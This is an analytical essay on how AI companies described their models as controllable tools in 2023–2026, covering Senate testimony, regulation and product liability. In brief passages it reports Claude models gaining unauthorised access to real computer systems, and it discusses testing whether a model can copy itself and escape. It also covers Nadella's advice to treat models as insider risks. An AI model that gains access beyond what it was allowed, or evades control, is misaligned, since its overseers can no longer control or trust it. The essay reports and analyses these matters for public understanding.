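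Those consultants could all keep, modify or discard what the model wrote. They had the notes in front of them, and the results of the group without AI show that they were skilled at this kind of problem. They had all the control Microsoft promised, yet as a group they would have done better without the model. The researchers chose the problem because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the gap doesn't measure how often reviewers fail in ordinary work, and a newer model might well solve it. But users can't tell in advance which problems a model will get wrong.

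Better models may not solve this problem. In an earlier study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 professional recruiters AI systems of varying quality to help them assess 44 CVs. The recruiters with the better system judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on each CV and were more likely to simply accept the system's recommendation.

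An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a wary manager reviews 40 drafts a day, 5% of which contain a serious mistake, and catches nine in ten of the bad ones. Two bad drafts arrive each day, and an average of 0.2 get through. Then a better model cuts the error rate to 2%, and the manager relaxes and catches only half. Only 0.8 bad drafts now arrive each day, but 0.4 get through, twice as many as before. The recruiters' behaviour suggests that the pattern is real.

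According to OpenAI's launch post, GPT-4 was well calibrated before fine-tuning, meaning that its confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right. Of the answers it rated 70% likely, roughly 70% were correct. The fine-tuning that taught it to follow instructions made the match worse, removing some of the information most useful to a reviewer who can't check everything and wants to know which answers to doubt.

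### "You don't fully understand"

On 16 April 2023, 60 Minutes broadcast a long report on Google's AI work. In the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that people in the field call one aspect of these systems a "black box". "You don't fully understand," he said, and it was hard to say why a system had given a particular answer or made a mistake. He added that engineers had some ideas and that their understanding was improving.

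Pelley asked why, in that case, Google had turned it loose on society. "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either," Pichai replied.

This argument has some merit, since patients trust surgeons without knowing how surgeons' brains work. But that trust rests on exams, licences, track records and the threat of being sued, and chatbots had hardly any of these in April 2023. Pichai gave a better answer elsewhere in the interview, when Pelley asked whether Bard was safe. He said he thought it was, "as an experiment in a limited way", and that Google was holding back more capable versions for further testing.

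Just before the exchange about the black box, the programme had offered an example of the mystery, reporting that one Google system had adapted to Bengali on its own, although nobody had trained it to know the language. AIwire (2023) reported that the linguist Emily Bender and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell disputed this. Mitchell thought the training data had most likely contained Bengali, and accused Google of choosing not to know what was in it. If she was right, the example shows a different kind of ignorance, because a company can find out what data it used, with some effort, whereas in 2023 nobody knew how to trace most of a large model's answers back to their causes.

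Pichai's admission about the black box is compatible with Microsoft's promise that "you're always in control." The promise is about what a user does with a draft, and the admission is about why the draft says what it says. The two are connected because no developer could reliably tell when its model was wrong, so users had to find and fix mistakes themselves. Microsoft's line "you decide what to keep, modify or discard" described this task in positive terms.

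Microsoft went too far in one sentence of its launch post, where it claimed to make clear "how the system makes decisions". It said it did this through notes on the system's limits, links to sources and reminders to check facts. These help a user judge a draft, but they don't explain how the system produced it.

The same broadcast showed how the job can go wrong even for experts. Manyika asked Bard about inflation, and it wrote an essay and recommended five books. CBS checked the titles days later and found none of the books existed. Pichai said no one in the field had solved the problem, and that whether it could be solved was "a matter of intense debate".

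### The same companies in 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and which explains how the model should behave and why. The 2023 launch post had listed what users could tell Claude to do, while the constitution is largely about Claude's own judgment. Claude may refuse a request it thinks is wrong, but may not resist people through deception or sabotage. When aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values, a much plainer admission than anything in the launch post.

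A constitution states how a company wants its model to behave, but training may not produce that behaviour. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The 37-page document should guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026) and covers the company's in-house models (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, described it as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). THE Journal reported that under the draft a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

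Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further in a post on 10 October, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella 2026). He advised companies to treat AI models as they treat powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence without being malicious. He conceded that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, as Pichai had more or less told Pelley. He also wrote that people can't "simply accept or reject" a model's "recommendations, answers, and actions", though accepting or rejecting them had been most of what Microsoft meant by control in March 2023.

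In 2023, Copilot's drafts waited for a person to review them, but the agents Nadella was later writing about can read a company's most sensitive data and act on it, often before anyone can review a draft. He did not think models could simply check one another, since that might leave one black box watching another. He wanted the controls outside the model, in software that limits what it can reach, records what it does and contains the damage. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, counted seven rules in Nadella's advice and quoted one instruction as "Trust the model the least".

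Copilot had one control from the start that didn't depend on how carefully anyone read the drafts. Microsoft said in its launch post that the system would show users only data they already had permission to see.

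## Altman's answers in the Senate, 16 May 2023

Two months after the product launches, Altman again called GPT-4 a tool, this time under oath before the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was well known for criticising the methods behind language models.

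Blumenthal opened by playing a statement that ChatGPT had written, in a voice that software had cloned from his Senate speeches. He and several colleagues thought Congress had failed to act in time on social media, and he wanted it to do better with AI. The companies seemed to agree. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies ever coming to senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

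### Blumenthal's question

In the first round of questions, Blumenthal quoted a sentence from 2015 in which Altman had called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest long-term nightmare. He asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared that concern.

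This was a generous reading, since the sentence was about human extinction, not jobs. It let Altman choose which of the two to address, and he chose jobs. He expected a significant effect on employment, said nobody could easily predict it, and believed that the jobs that followed would be far better. Then he said it was "important to understand and think about GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature", that it was easy to get confused about this, and that people had "a great deal of control" over how they used it.

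Nobody had asked whether GPT-4 was a creature. Altman may have been replying to the old sentence about superhuman machines, or repeating a phrase he had already used with Lex Fridman. Either way, he was both describing GPT-4 and advising the senators how to think about it. By control he meant users' control over how they use the system. This was a smaller and more careful claim than the one he made to ABC in March, that the tool was "very much in human control". The smaller claim was a fair description of ChatGPT at the time.

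Altman's reply did not answer Blumenthal, though, because the sentence Blumenthal had quoted was about machines far more capable than GPT-4. Marcus noticed, and when his turn came to discuss jobs, he said he didn't know whether he was allowed to do this, but "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment". He added that Altman had never told the senators what the fear was, and that it would be relevant to find out.

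When Blumenthal invited him to respond, Altman said his worst fear was that "we, the field, the technology, the industry" would cause significant harm to the world. He said this could happen in many ways, and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He said he and his colleagues had started the company to prevent that. He was franker than in his first answer, but he still did not say what the harm would be or whether he stood by the sentence from 2015. Later in the hearing, when senators asked him what a law should cover, he named some particular dangers.

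### Tasks and jobs

Altman also said in his first answer that GPT-4 and similar systems "are good at doing tasks, not jobs", and that people were already using GPT-4 to do their own jobs more efficiently. This fits with calling it a tool, because a tool helps with part of the work and a person does the rest. But two sentences later he said that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones that OpenAI believed would be much better.

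The two statements can both be true. Suppose ten people answer a shop's customer emails, each spending five hours a day drafting replies and three on refunds and awkward cases. If GPT-4 cuts the drafting to one hour each, the team's work shrinks from 80 hours a day to 40. The model has taken over most of one task and nobody's whole job, yet five people could now do the work of ten. Whether the other five stay depends on whether the shop has other work for them. "Tasks, not jobs" was a reasonable description of GPT-4, but workers can't learn much from it about whether they will keep their jobs.

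Altman based his optimism on history, which he described as one long technological revolution in which better tools let people move on to more ambitious and satisfying work. Marcus replied that past performance was no guarantee of the future. He expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to eventually replace a large fraction of jobs, though perhaps not for 50 years. Altman agreed that very powerful systems would change the landscape, but said he was "just more optimistic" about people's ability to find new things to do.

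Altman told Blumenthal that softening the impact of job losses would take "mostly action by government". His written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), listed job displacement among the effects he expected in the near term, along with new jobs and higher productivity. He also wrote that OpenAI was funding research into possible remedies, such as modernising unemployment insurance.

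Journalists emphasized different parts of the hearing. Fortune (2023) ran an Associated Press story that began with Altman's call for government intervention, while Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* (2023) put his words about automating jobs directly under the headline.

### Elections and search warrants

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee responsible for election law, had tried ChatGPT with her staff. They asked it for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a Lutheran church in Bloomington, telling voters where to go instead. The tweet directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, which she called "a completely fake thing".

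Altman said ChatGPT was different from social media, though he found the comparison tempting. He described it as "a tool that a user is using" to produce content more efficiently. He said the user could change the text, test its accuracy or ask for another version before it spread through social media or in other ways. He called ChatGPT a "single-player experience".

This answer again described the existing product and concerned user control. It was accurate, and Klobuchar's staff had spotted the false address. But a false address harms the voter who reads the tweet, and that voter can't edit it or ask for another version. If the user means to mislead voters, giving the user more control makes things worse.

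Altman seemed to recognise this, because he went on to talk about developer control. He said that ChatGPT refused some requests, that OpenAI had usage policies, and that its monitoring could detect someone producing a lot of such tweets "even if generating one tweet is okay". This was a better reply to Klobuchar than the comparison with social media, but a limited one. She pointed out that there would be other platforms, which OpenAI could not monitor.

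Altman's reply to Klobuchar, which treated the user as the one shaping the text, is also in tension with his earlier answer to Hawley about models influencing people. Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use models that predict public opinion to work out how to sway voters. Altman said that the more general ability of these models "to manipulate, to persuade" was one of his areas of greatest concern. Marcus added that models might do this without anyone intending it, and cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, which found that working with an opinionated language model changed its users' views. People whose opinions a chatbot has shifted still decide what to do with its output, but they have less control than they appear to.

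The other answer was about policing. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, imagined the police asking a judge for a search warrant because a model had predicted what someone would do. Altman said people should continue to understand that "these are tools that humans use to make human judgments" and should not take away human judgment. He did not think anyone should be prosecuted based on an AI system's output.

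This was advice about what police and courts should do, although Altman phrased part of it as a fact. A law could stop a police force from treating a language model's output as proof, but nothing in the model itself does. Altman's wish therefore depends on public control, even though officers and judges would be using the tool.

Keeping a human in the decision may not be enough either. Suppose the police tell a judge that a model estimates a 90% chance that a man is storing stolen goods. If the evidence were a neighbour's statement, the judge could ask what the neighbour saw and from where. The judge may have nothing useful to ask about the model's estimate, since its makers can't fully explain its answers. A judge who signs the warrant has formally made the decision, but mostly by relying on the number. The recruiters who judged CVs less accurately with the better AI system also had the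 final say.

### Licences for later models

Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, asked Altman why he was so willing to have a new agency regulate his company. Altman said that OpenAI had been clear about the upsides and the downsides. Graham said, "But it's a tool." Altman went on, "And so that's why we think we need an agency." Graham again called it a tool, a major one that a lot of people would use, and Altman replied that it was "a major new technology".

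Graham then compared it to a ladder, saying that you can sue the makers if a ladder doesn't work and that there are standards for making one. Altman said that was why OpenAI agreed with him. Montgomery had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in her opening statement, calling AI "just a tool" as a reason to regulate its uses rather than the technology.

Altman's most detailed proposal came in reply to John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology, deliberately or not, to kill everyone. Then he asked what two or three rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave him three:

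1. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
2. The government would set safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. One example was whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild".
3. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would check whether a model met the standards.

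The second rule's example, a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape, would be unnecessary for an ordinary tool. It makes sense only if some future system might act on its own, which is roughly what people fear when they call AI a creature. Altman's position was still consistent, because he had called only GPT-4 a tool, and testers had found early versions of it ineffective at replicating. But if each new model needs the test, a company has to establish that each one is a tool and can't assume it of the technology in general.

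Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, could not imagine a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology. Altman told her that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence, which he thought might take a long time, though he was not sure. He agreed that the government could require labels on AI-generated images without creating a new agency.

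Altman was much less clear about what a law should cover. When Ossoff asked him to define this, he said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on what the model could do. Ossoff asked which capabilities he meant. Altman wanted to follow up later, but when Ossoff insisted, he suggested two "in the spirit of just opining": the ability to help create new biological agents, and the ability to persuade, manipulate or influence a person's behaviour or beliefs.

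Altman had told Hawley that existing models could already do some persuading. Read literally, the persuasion threshold would therefore have required a licence for GPT-4, although he had just told Hirono that licensing was not meant for existing models. It would be unfair to hold him to an answer he had asked not to give on the spot, but he also had a chance to settle the matter in writing. *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), his replies of 22 June to senators' follow-up questions, supported licences for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". It compared them with the licences required in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. It did not mention persuasion as a threshold, and it left open exactly how to define the models that would need a licence.

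Kennedy had also asked in writing for a list of the tests a model must pass before release. Altman had said at the hearing that he wanted the government to require such tests, but his written reply described OpenAI's process instead. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. For some risks, the company set numerical targets, such as the share of a harmful category that a model should refuse. For others, it judged whether its understanding of the risk had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, which reported what the company had tested and found.

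Altman said that OpenAI was still refining the process and that the whole field was working on standard tests, so the lack of a list is understandable. But it means he was asking the government to impose a kind of rule that his own company had not yet written down.

Senator Warren and Representative Trahan later wrote to Altman, quoting his written testimony that it was "vital" for AI companies to follow safety requirements, including testing before release. Their letter also cited a June 2024 report of OpenAI insiders warning about a "reckless" race for dominance.

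Licensing would give the government control over releases, but until a law existed, the companies decided when to stop. Hawley asked whether they should stop now, as the open letter of March had demanded. Altman said OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. He thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong idea and that the important things were audits, safety standards and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. He expected that OpenAI would some day find something it did not understand and would need to pause, "but we don't see that yet". He must have meant something alarming, since he had told Fridman in March that the company did not always understand why GPT-4 did one thing and not another.

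The official record is the more reliable source for this answer. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush version published on the day of the hearing, attributes it to Senator Hawley. It also misquotes Graham's remark "But it's a tool" as "what is the tool" and attributes it to Altman. Hendrix did warn readers to check quotations against the video.

### Marcus's objections

Marcus agreed with much of this programme, including the agency and testing before release, but he disagreed with Altman about the systems already in use. He compared them to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control", and Blumenthal thought a bomb in a china shop might be a closer comparison.

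His first reason was that even the makers did not entirely understand how the systems worked. The systems also made things up, and one had accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another, which millions of children could use, had told someone posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents so she could travel with a 31-year-old man.

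Marcus also told Hirono that a company couldn't simply instruct a model to avoid harm, because nobody knew how to build a system that understands harm "in the full breadth of its meaning". Developers instead gathered examples, labelled them, and had the system judge whether a new case resembled the old ones, so a request that was harmful in an unfamiliar way might not resemble any of them.

All of this concerns developer control, so it does not contradict what Altman had said about how people use GPT-4. The user who asked about the law professor could have checked the answer and rejected it. But the company had not meant its chatbot to make the accusation, and the professor had no control over what it said.

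Sydney was the turning point for Marcus. He had expected it to make things up, but he had also expected Microsoft to withdraw it for a while once the problems were public, as companies had done with two earlier chatbots, Tay and Galactica. Microsoft limited the length of the chats and kept it running. In mid-February he stopped writing much about the technical side of AI and turned to policy. His complaint here was less that Microsoft could not control the chatbot than that nobody outside the company could force Microsoft to control it. He wanted a review like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines before a company could release a system to something like 100 million people.

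He twice raised Auto-GPT, a program that let GPT-4 pursue a goal by itself, because he worried about computer security. "Auto-GPT frightens me," he told Hirono, and he thought companies should have to satisfy an outside agency about the security risks before releasing such a product. Later he said it was probably fine for these systems to search the web, but he asked whether people wanted them to be able to order equipment or chemistry supplies.

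Marcus wrongly said that OpenAI's plugins had led to Auto-GPT. The program appeared only a week after OpenAI announced the plugins, and it called GPT-4 directly. It was also not very dangerous at the time, since it mostly got stuck. But Marcus's objection still held, because anyone could publish a program that turned a chatbot into an agent, and no agency had to review it first. Altman had told the senators that people had a great deal of control over how they used GPT-4, and one thing they had used it for was building agents like Auto-GPT. He did not respond to Marcus's example at the hearing.

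His written testimony comes closer to a response. Altman called language models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and conceded that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure, in large part "because these systems are still human-directed". Millions of people will give the system instructions that nobody at OpenAI has thought of. In March he had used much the same fact, that people direct the system, to reassure ABC's viewers.

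Both uses of the fact are reasonable, and together they show that the two kinds of control can conflict. The more freely people can direct the system, the less its maker knows about what it will do. The word "still" also leaves open the possibility that later systems will not be human-directed. In June, Altman used the point differently in a reply about liability, writing that the results of AI systems "respond to human-driven commands" and that users should share responsibility for them.

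Marcus told the senators that he was sitting closer to Altman than he ever had except once, and that from there Altman's sincerity about his fears was physically apparent in a way that television did not convey.

### What Altman told reporters

After the hearing, reporters asked Altman how quickly AI could become "self-aware" if Congress did not regulate it. He said there was a huge amount of speculation on that question. *Anti-'Terminator'* (Colton and Murray, 2023), a Fox News report, quotes him as saying it was very important to "keep talking about this as a tool, not a creature", because it was so tempting to anthropomorphise it. He said he understood where the anxiety came from, but thought it was "the wrong frame".

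This time Altman gave advice about how to talk. He offered no date and no reason to think that AI would not become self-aware. The temptation to see a person in a machine is a good reason to be careful, but it isn't evidence about what the machine is or will be. Altman was also less definite about what he was calling a tool. Earlier in the hearing he had said that GPT-4 was a tool, but now, in reply to a question about future AI, he said that "this" was. When Blumenthal asked Marcus much the same question, Marcus said he had no idea, because nobody really understood what self-awareness was.

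Fox News also asked Altman for examples of "scary AI". He named an AI that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computer systems. Neither would have to be self-aware or want anything. A person could direct both, as Altman said people directed GPT-4, and that is why they would be frightening. These examples answer Blumenthal's question about his biggest nightmare better than either answer he gave in the hearing room. The hacking example has since become less hypothetical, as the three incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026 showed.

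Altman did not always follow his own advice about comparisons with people. In his written testimony he was careful to put quotation marks round "understand" when he wrote that models understand what users ask. But when Blumenthal asked in writing how AI companies should compensate the people whose work they train on, Altman replied in June that training was "in some ways" like a person learning a foreign language by immersion. Such a person, he wrote, does not memorise the books and conversations they encounter, but masters the basics of the language and applies them to new ideas.

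The comparison helps explain why a model is not a store of copied texts, and he did qualify it. In the same replies he went further, writing about the use of artists' work to train models that OpenAI did not believe "anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted". A senator who had taken his advice in May to think of the model as a tool might reasonably have asked whether "anyone" included the model.

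## "Just a tool": regulating uses, and who is liable

Christina Montgomery of IBM told senators in May that AI was "just a tool", and that Congress should therefore regulate its uses rather than the technology itself.

### IBM's wrench

In her written statement, Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery*, compared AI to a wrench. People can use the same wrench to put together a desk or an aeroplane, and the rules for desks and aeroplanes differ because of what people do with them, whatever tool went into making them. IBM wanted AI rules to work the same way, a policy it called "precision regulation". The policy had four parts:

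1. **Different rules for different risks.** The strictest rules would apply to the uses that could do the most harm. A chatbot that recommends restaurants matters less than a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job.
2. **Clearly defined risks.** The government would say in advance which uses are high-risk, judging by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is, so that companies would know which rules they had to follow.
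3. **Transparency.** People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and whether they can reach a human instead. Developers should also disclose how a model performs and what data they trained it on.
4. **Showing the impact.** Companies that put AI to high-risk uses would have to test it for bias and other effects on the public, and to keep testing it afterwards.

The policy was older than ChatGPT. American Banker traced it to a 2020 blog post from IBM's policy lab. Most commercial AI in 2020 did one task, such as sorting job applications or matching faces, so a regulator could usually tell from the product how people would use it.

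Montgomery also told the senators that "these systems are within our control today, as are the solutions", and in her written statement she gave this as the reason not to pause AI development for six months. She did not say whom she meant by "our". IBM sold AI to businesses for particular purposes and could reasonably have said this about its own products. If she also meant ChatGPT or Bing, she was claiming more control than OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed, since both had admitted that their models did things they had not intended and could not always explain. She may instead have been expressing a hope that Congress and the companies could still agree on rules in time.

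### Hirono, Graham and Booker

Mazie Hirono thought that regulating uses would not be enough. She pointed out that someone could ask an AI system for a funny joke and then ask the same system for something close to election fraud. She had run out of time, so Montgomery did not reply. Hirono's example is a problem for the second part of IBM's plan, because a chatbot's maker doesn't choose a use for it that a regulator could look up. The government can still punish the fraud, but the person who commits it may be anonymous or abroad. The developer is easy to find and may be able to train the model to refuse.

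Lindsey Graham asked Montgomery whether an agency should regulate the technology, and she said she didn't think so. He told her he could not understand how anyone could say that about "the most transformative technology maybe ever". When he asked about licences, she conceded that some AI tools might need one. Her best argument against an agency, which she made a little later to Chris Coons of Delaware, was that setting one up could delay action on present harms and that existing regulators already had powers in their own fields. Coons answered that those regulators were short of money and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and she seems to have agreed.

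Cory Booker of New Jersey doubted that anyone could write a complete list of high-risk uses. "We don't know all of them," he said. He compared AI to the car, which several federal agencies regulate. A law can let officials add to the list, as the EU's does, but they may often add a use only after it has hurt somebody.

Booker then asked whether Montgomery could imagine needing a specialised agency as well. "Oh, absolutely," she said, according to Hendrix's transcript. But in an opinion piece for The Hill later that year, Montgomery (2023) wrote that Congress should make smart use of existing agencies rather than create something new "from scratch".

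### Does the conclusion follow?

Montgomery had to assume that governments should regulate tools only through their uses to get from "AI is a tool" to "regulate only its uses". But governments often regulate the tools themselves too. They set safety standards for cars as well as rules for drivers, and they approve medicines as well as license the doctors who prescribe them. A wrench is an unusually easy case for regulating only uses, because it does very little by itself, the buyer can see how it works, and its maker can do almost nothing to stop someone misusing it.

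Montgomery's comparison works well when the harm depends on the setting. An aircraft repair station has to calibrate the torque wrenches it uses to check its work, but someone using the same wrench to assemble a desk at home does not. Similarly, a chatbot's bad restaurant recommendation spoils an evening, but a lender that relies on equally bad output may refuse someone a mortgage. A single standard for both would be too strict for restaurant recommendations or too lax for mortgage decisions.

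Regulating uses works much less well for faults that a model has before anyone chooses a use for it. Suppose that 300 products run on the same language model and that a regulator classes 15 of them as high-risk. All 300 inherit the model's tendency to make things up and its weakness to prompt injection. Under IBM's plan, the makers of the 15 high-risk products would each have to test for these faults, although none of them can retrain the model, and the makers of the other 285 would not have to test at all. A rule for the developer would apply to the company that could fix the faults. Montgomery herself accepted one such rule, a duty on developers to disclose their training data, which applies whatever people use the model for.

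Altman had also called AI a tool, but he asked for an agency. Although the two companies shared that description, they disagreed about how much harm a model can do before anyone picks a use for it, and about who is best placed to prevent that harm.

### OpenAI in Brussels

Eight months before the hearing, OpenAI had made an argument very like Montgomery's. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The EU was then drafting its AI Act, which sorted AI mainly by use and set strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight.

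Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems, which people can use for many different tasks, as high-risk. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper that tied the risk to how people use a system. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, although it conceded that people could use its capabilities in high-risk ways.

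In the white paper, OpenAI also asked the EU to drop a proposed amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that a person could mistake for authentic human work. It wanted the EU to rely instead on a duty to label AI-generated content. It asked for exceptions in employment and education, so that a system could draft job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to check, without being classed as high-risk. It also wanted developers to be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to reassess it.

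The version that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment, along with earlier wording that suggested general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It put a shorter list of duties on the developers of "foundation models", large models that others build products on. OpenAI told TIME it had supported that separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted but weaker evidence that it caused the changes, because Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing.

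Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, complained that OpenAI boasted to politicians about its safety measures but refused to have them made a legal minimum. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did accept a duty to label. The company could also have replied that its white paper was about GPT-3, while Altman wanted licences for models more capable than any that yet existed. The two positions are therefore consistent, but they would also, conveniently, have spared OpenAI's existing products the strictest rules in both Brussels and Washington.

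The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. Developers of these models must try to make them misbehave in tests, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the stricter duties for that use.

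OpenAI's central point therefore survived, because the Act does not treat a general-purpose model as high-risk in itself. But the Act regulates such models, partly by the computing power used to train them, which is the kind of threshold Altman had described to Jon Ossoff as the easiest. Montgomery had told Coons that the EU's approach was "very consistent" with precision regulation, but the final law regulated the technology as well as its uses.

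### Whom to sue

Rules of this kind try to prevent harm. The senators also wanted to know who would pay when prevention failed.

Dick Durbin raised Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Altman said he did not yet know the right answer for AI, but that a very new technology needed a new framework. He said companies like OpenAI bore a lot of responsibility for the tools they released, "but tool users do as well", and so did the businesses that built products on the models.

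Graham asked more directly, "This tool you create, if I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman began to say that this was beyond his legal knowledge, then said that companies should have clear responsibility. He told Graham that Section 230 was not the right framework and that he did not think OpenAI was claiming any protection of that kind.

Section 230 might not protect a chatbot's maker, mainly because, as Gary Marcus argued, generating content is fundamentally different from reproducing it. The statute protects a service from liability for information that somebody else provided. When a user posts a lie about a neighbour on a social network, the network only hosts it, but when a chatbot makes up the lie, no other person has written that sentence. A company's lawyers could still argue that the information came from the user's prompt and the people who wrote the training data, and Marcus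 warned that the question was not settled.

Josh Hawley preferred courts to a new agency because he thought companies usually captured the agencies that regulated them. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. Altman asked whether people couldn't already do that. Marcus didn't want to rule lawsuits out, but he noted that they can take a decade and that existing laws had gaps. Hawley replied that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars.

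Montgomery said that AI "is not a shield". A company that discriminates in lending or hiring because it relied too heavily on an AI tool is responsible, as it would be if a human had made the decision. She was right, and this is the strongest part of IBM's case for using existing law. A rejected applicant can sue the lender that used the tool, but Montgomery did not say when either of them could sue the tool's developer.

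Her written answers of 5 June were more cautious about lawsuits. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, Montgomery (2023) told Durbin that judges could mostly work these questions out from existing common law, so AI needed no new liability framework. IBM did not want Section 230 to cover AI. But it wanted enforcement by government agencies "rather than through a private right of action", which Hawley had proposed, and it wanted federal law to override state laws on similar matters. At the hearing, she had agreed ("No, that's exactly right") when Richard Blumenthal remarked that the duty of care she favoured fitted the idea of a private right of action.

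### If the ladder breaks

Graham had pointed out that you can sue the people who make a ladder if the ladder doesn't work. American courts have long decided cases about defective tools. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court adopted the modern rule for such cases after a man was injured by a power tool that worked as a saw, a drill and a lathe. William Greenman was shaping a piece of wood on it when the wood flew out and hit his forehead. Expert witnesses blamed inadequate screws. The court held that a manufacturer is liable if it sells a product knowing that buyers will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Most other states adopted some version of this rule, which lawyers call strict liability.

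The law recognises three kinds of defect, and a ladder could have any of them.

| Kind of defect | In a ladder | In a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing: one item departs from the design | One rung left the factory cracked | Rare, since users generally share the same model |
| Design: every item has the fault, and a safer design was practical | The feet are too narrow, so the ladder tips | The model continues a dangerous conversation that a safer version would have ended |
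| Warning: the maker did not mention a hidden danger | No label says that an aluminium ladder conducts electricity | Nobody tells parents that the safeguards can weaken in a long conversation |

Users have responsibilities too, as Altman said, but a maker can't simply blame them. Ladder makers know that people stand on the top step, so they have to allow for it by adding a warning or changing the design. Misuse generally clears the maker completely only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, many courts divide the blame between the maker and the user.

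Calling a chatbot a tool therefore doesn't reduce its maker's liability. If anything, it helps the person suing, because strict liability covers tools. It is harder to say whether a court will treat a chatbot as a product at all. Courts have usually applied strict liability to physical goods and refused to apply it to ideas. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled against two people who had become seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat. The court held that the book was a product but the information in it was not. A chatbot gives information, as the encyclopedia did, but it is also a machine that somebody designed to behave in a certain way, like a power tool.

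### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A Florida case came closest to an answer. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots take on the personalities of fictional characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had been struggling with his mental health, and she alleged that a chatbot modelled on a "Game of Thrones" character had encouraged him to take his own life. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), she argued that strict liability should apply because the harm to minors arose from "foreseeable use" of the products.

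The companies asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. On 21 May 2025 she rejected that argument, at least for that early stage of the case, as OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reported. She also let the product-liability claims continue, but she treated the app as a product only so far as Garcia was complaining of defects in the app itself, and not of the ideas or expressions in it. AI CERTs, a training company, summed up her order more broadly, as treating the chatbot as a product.

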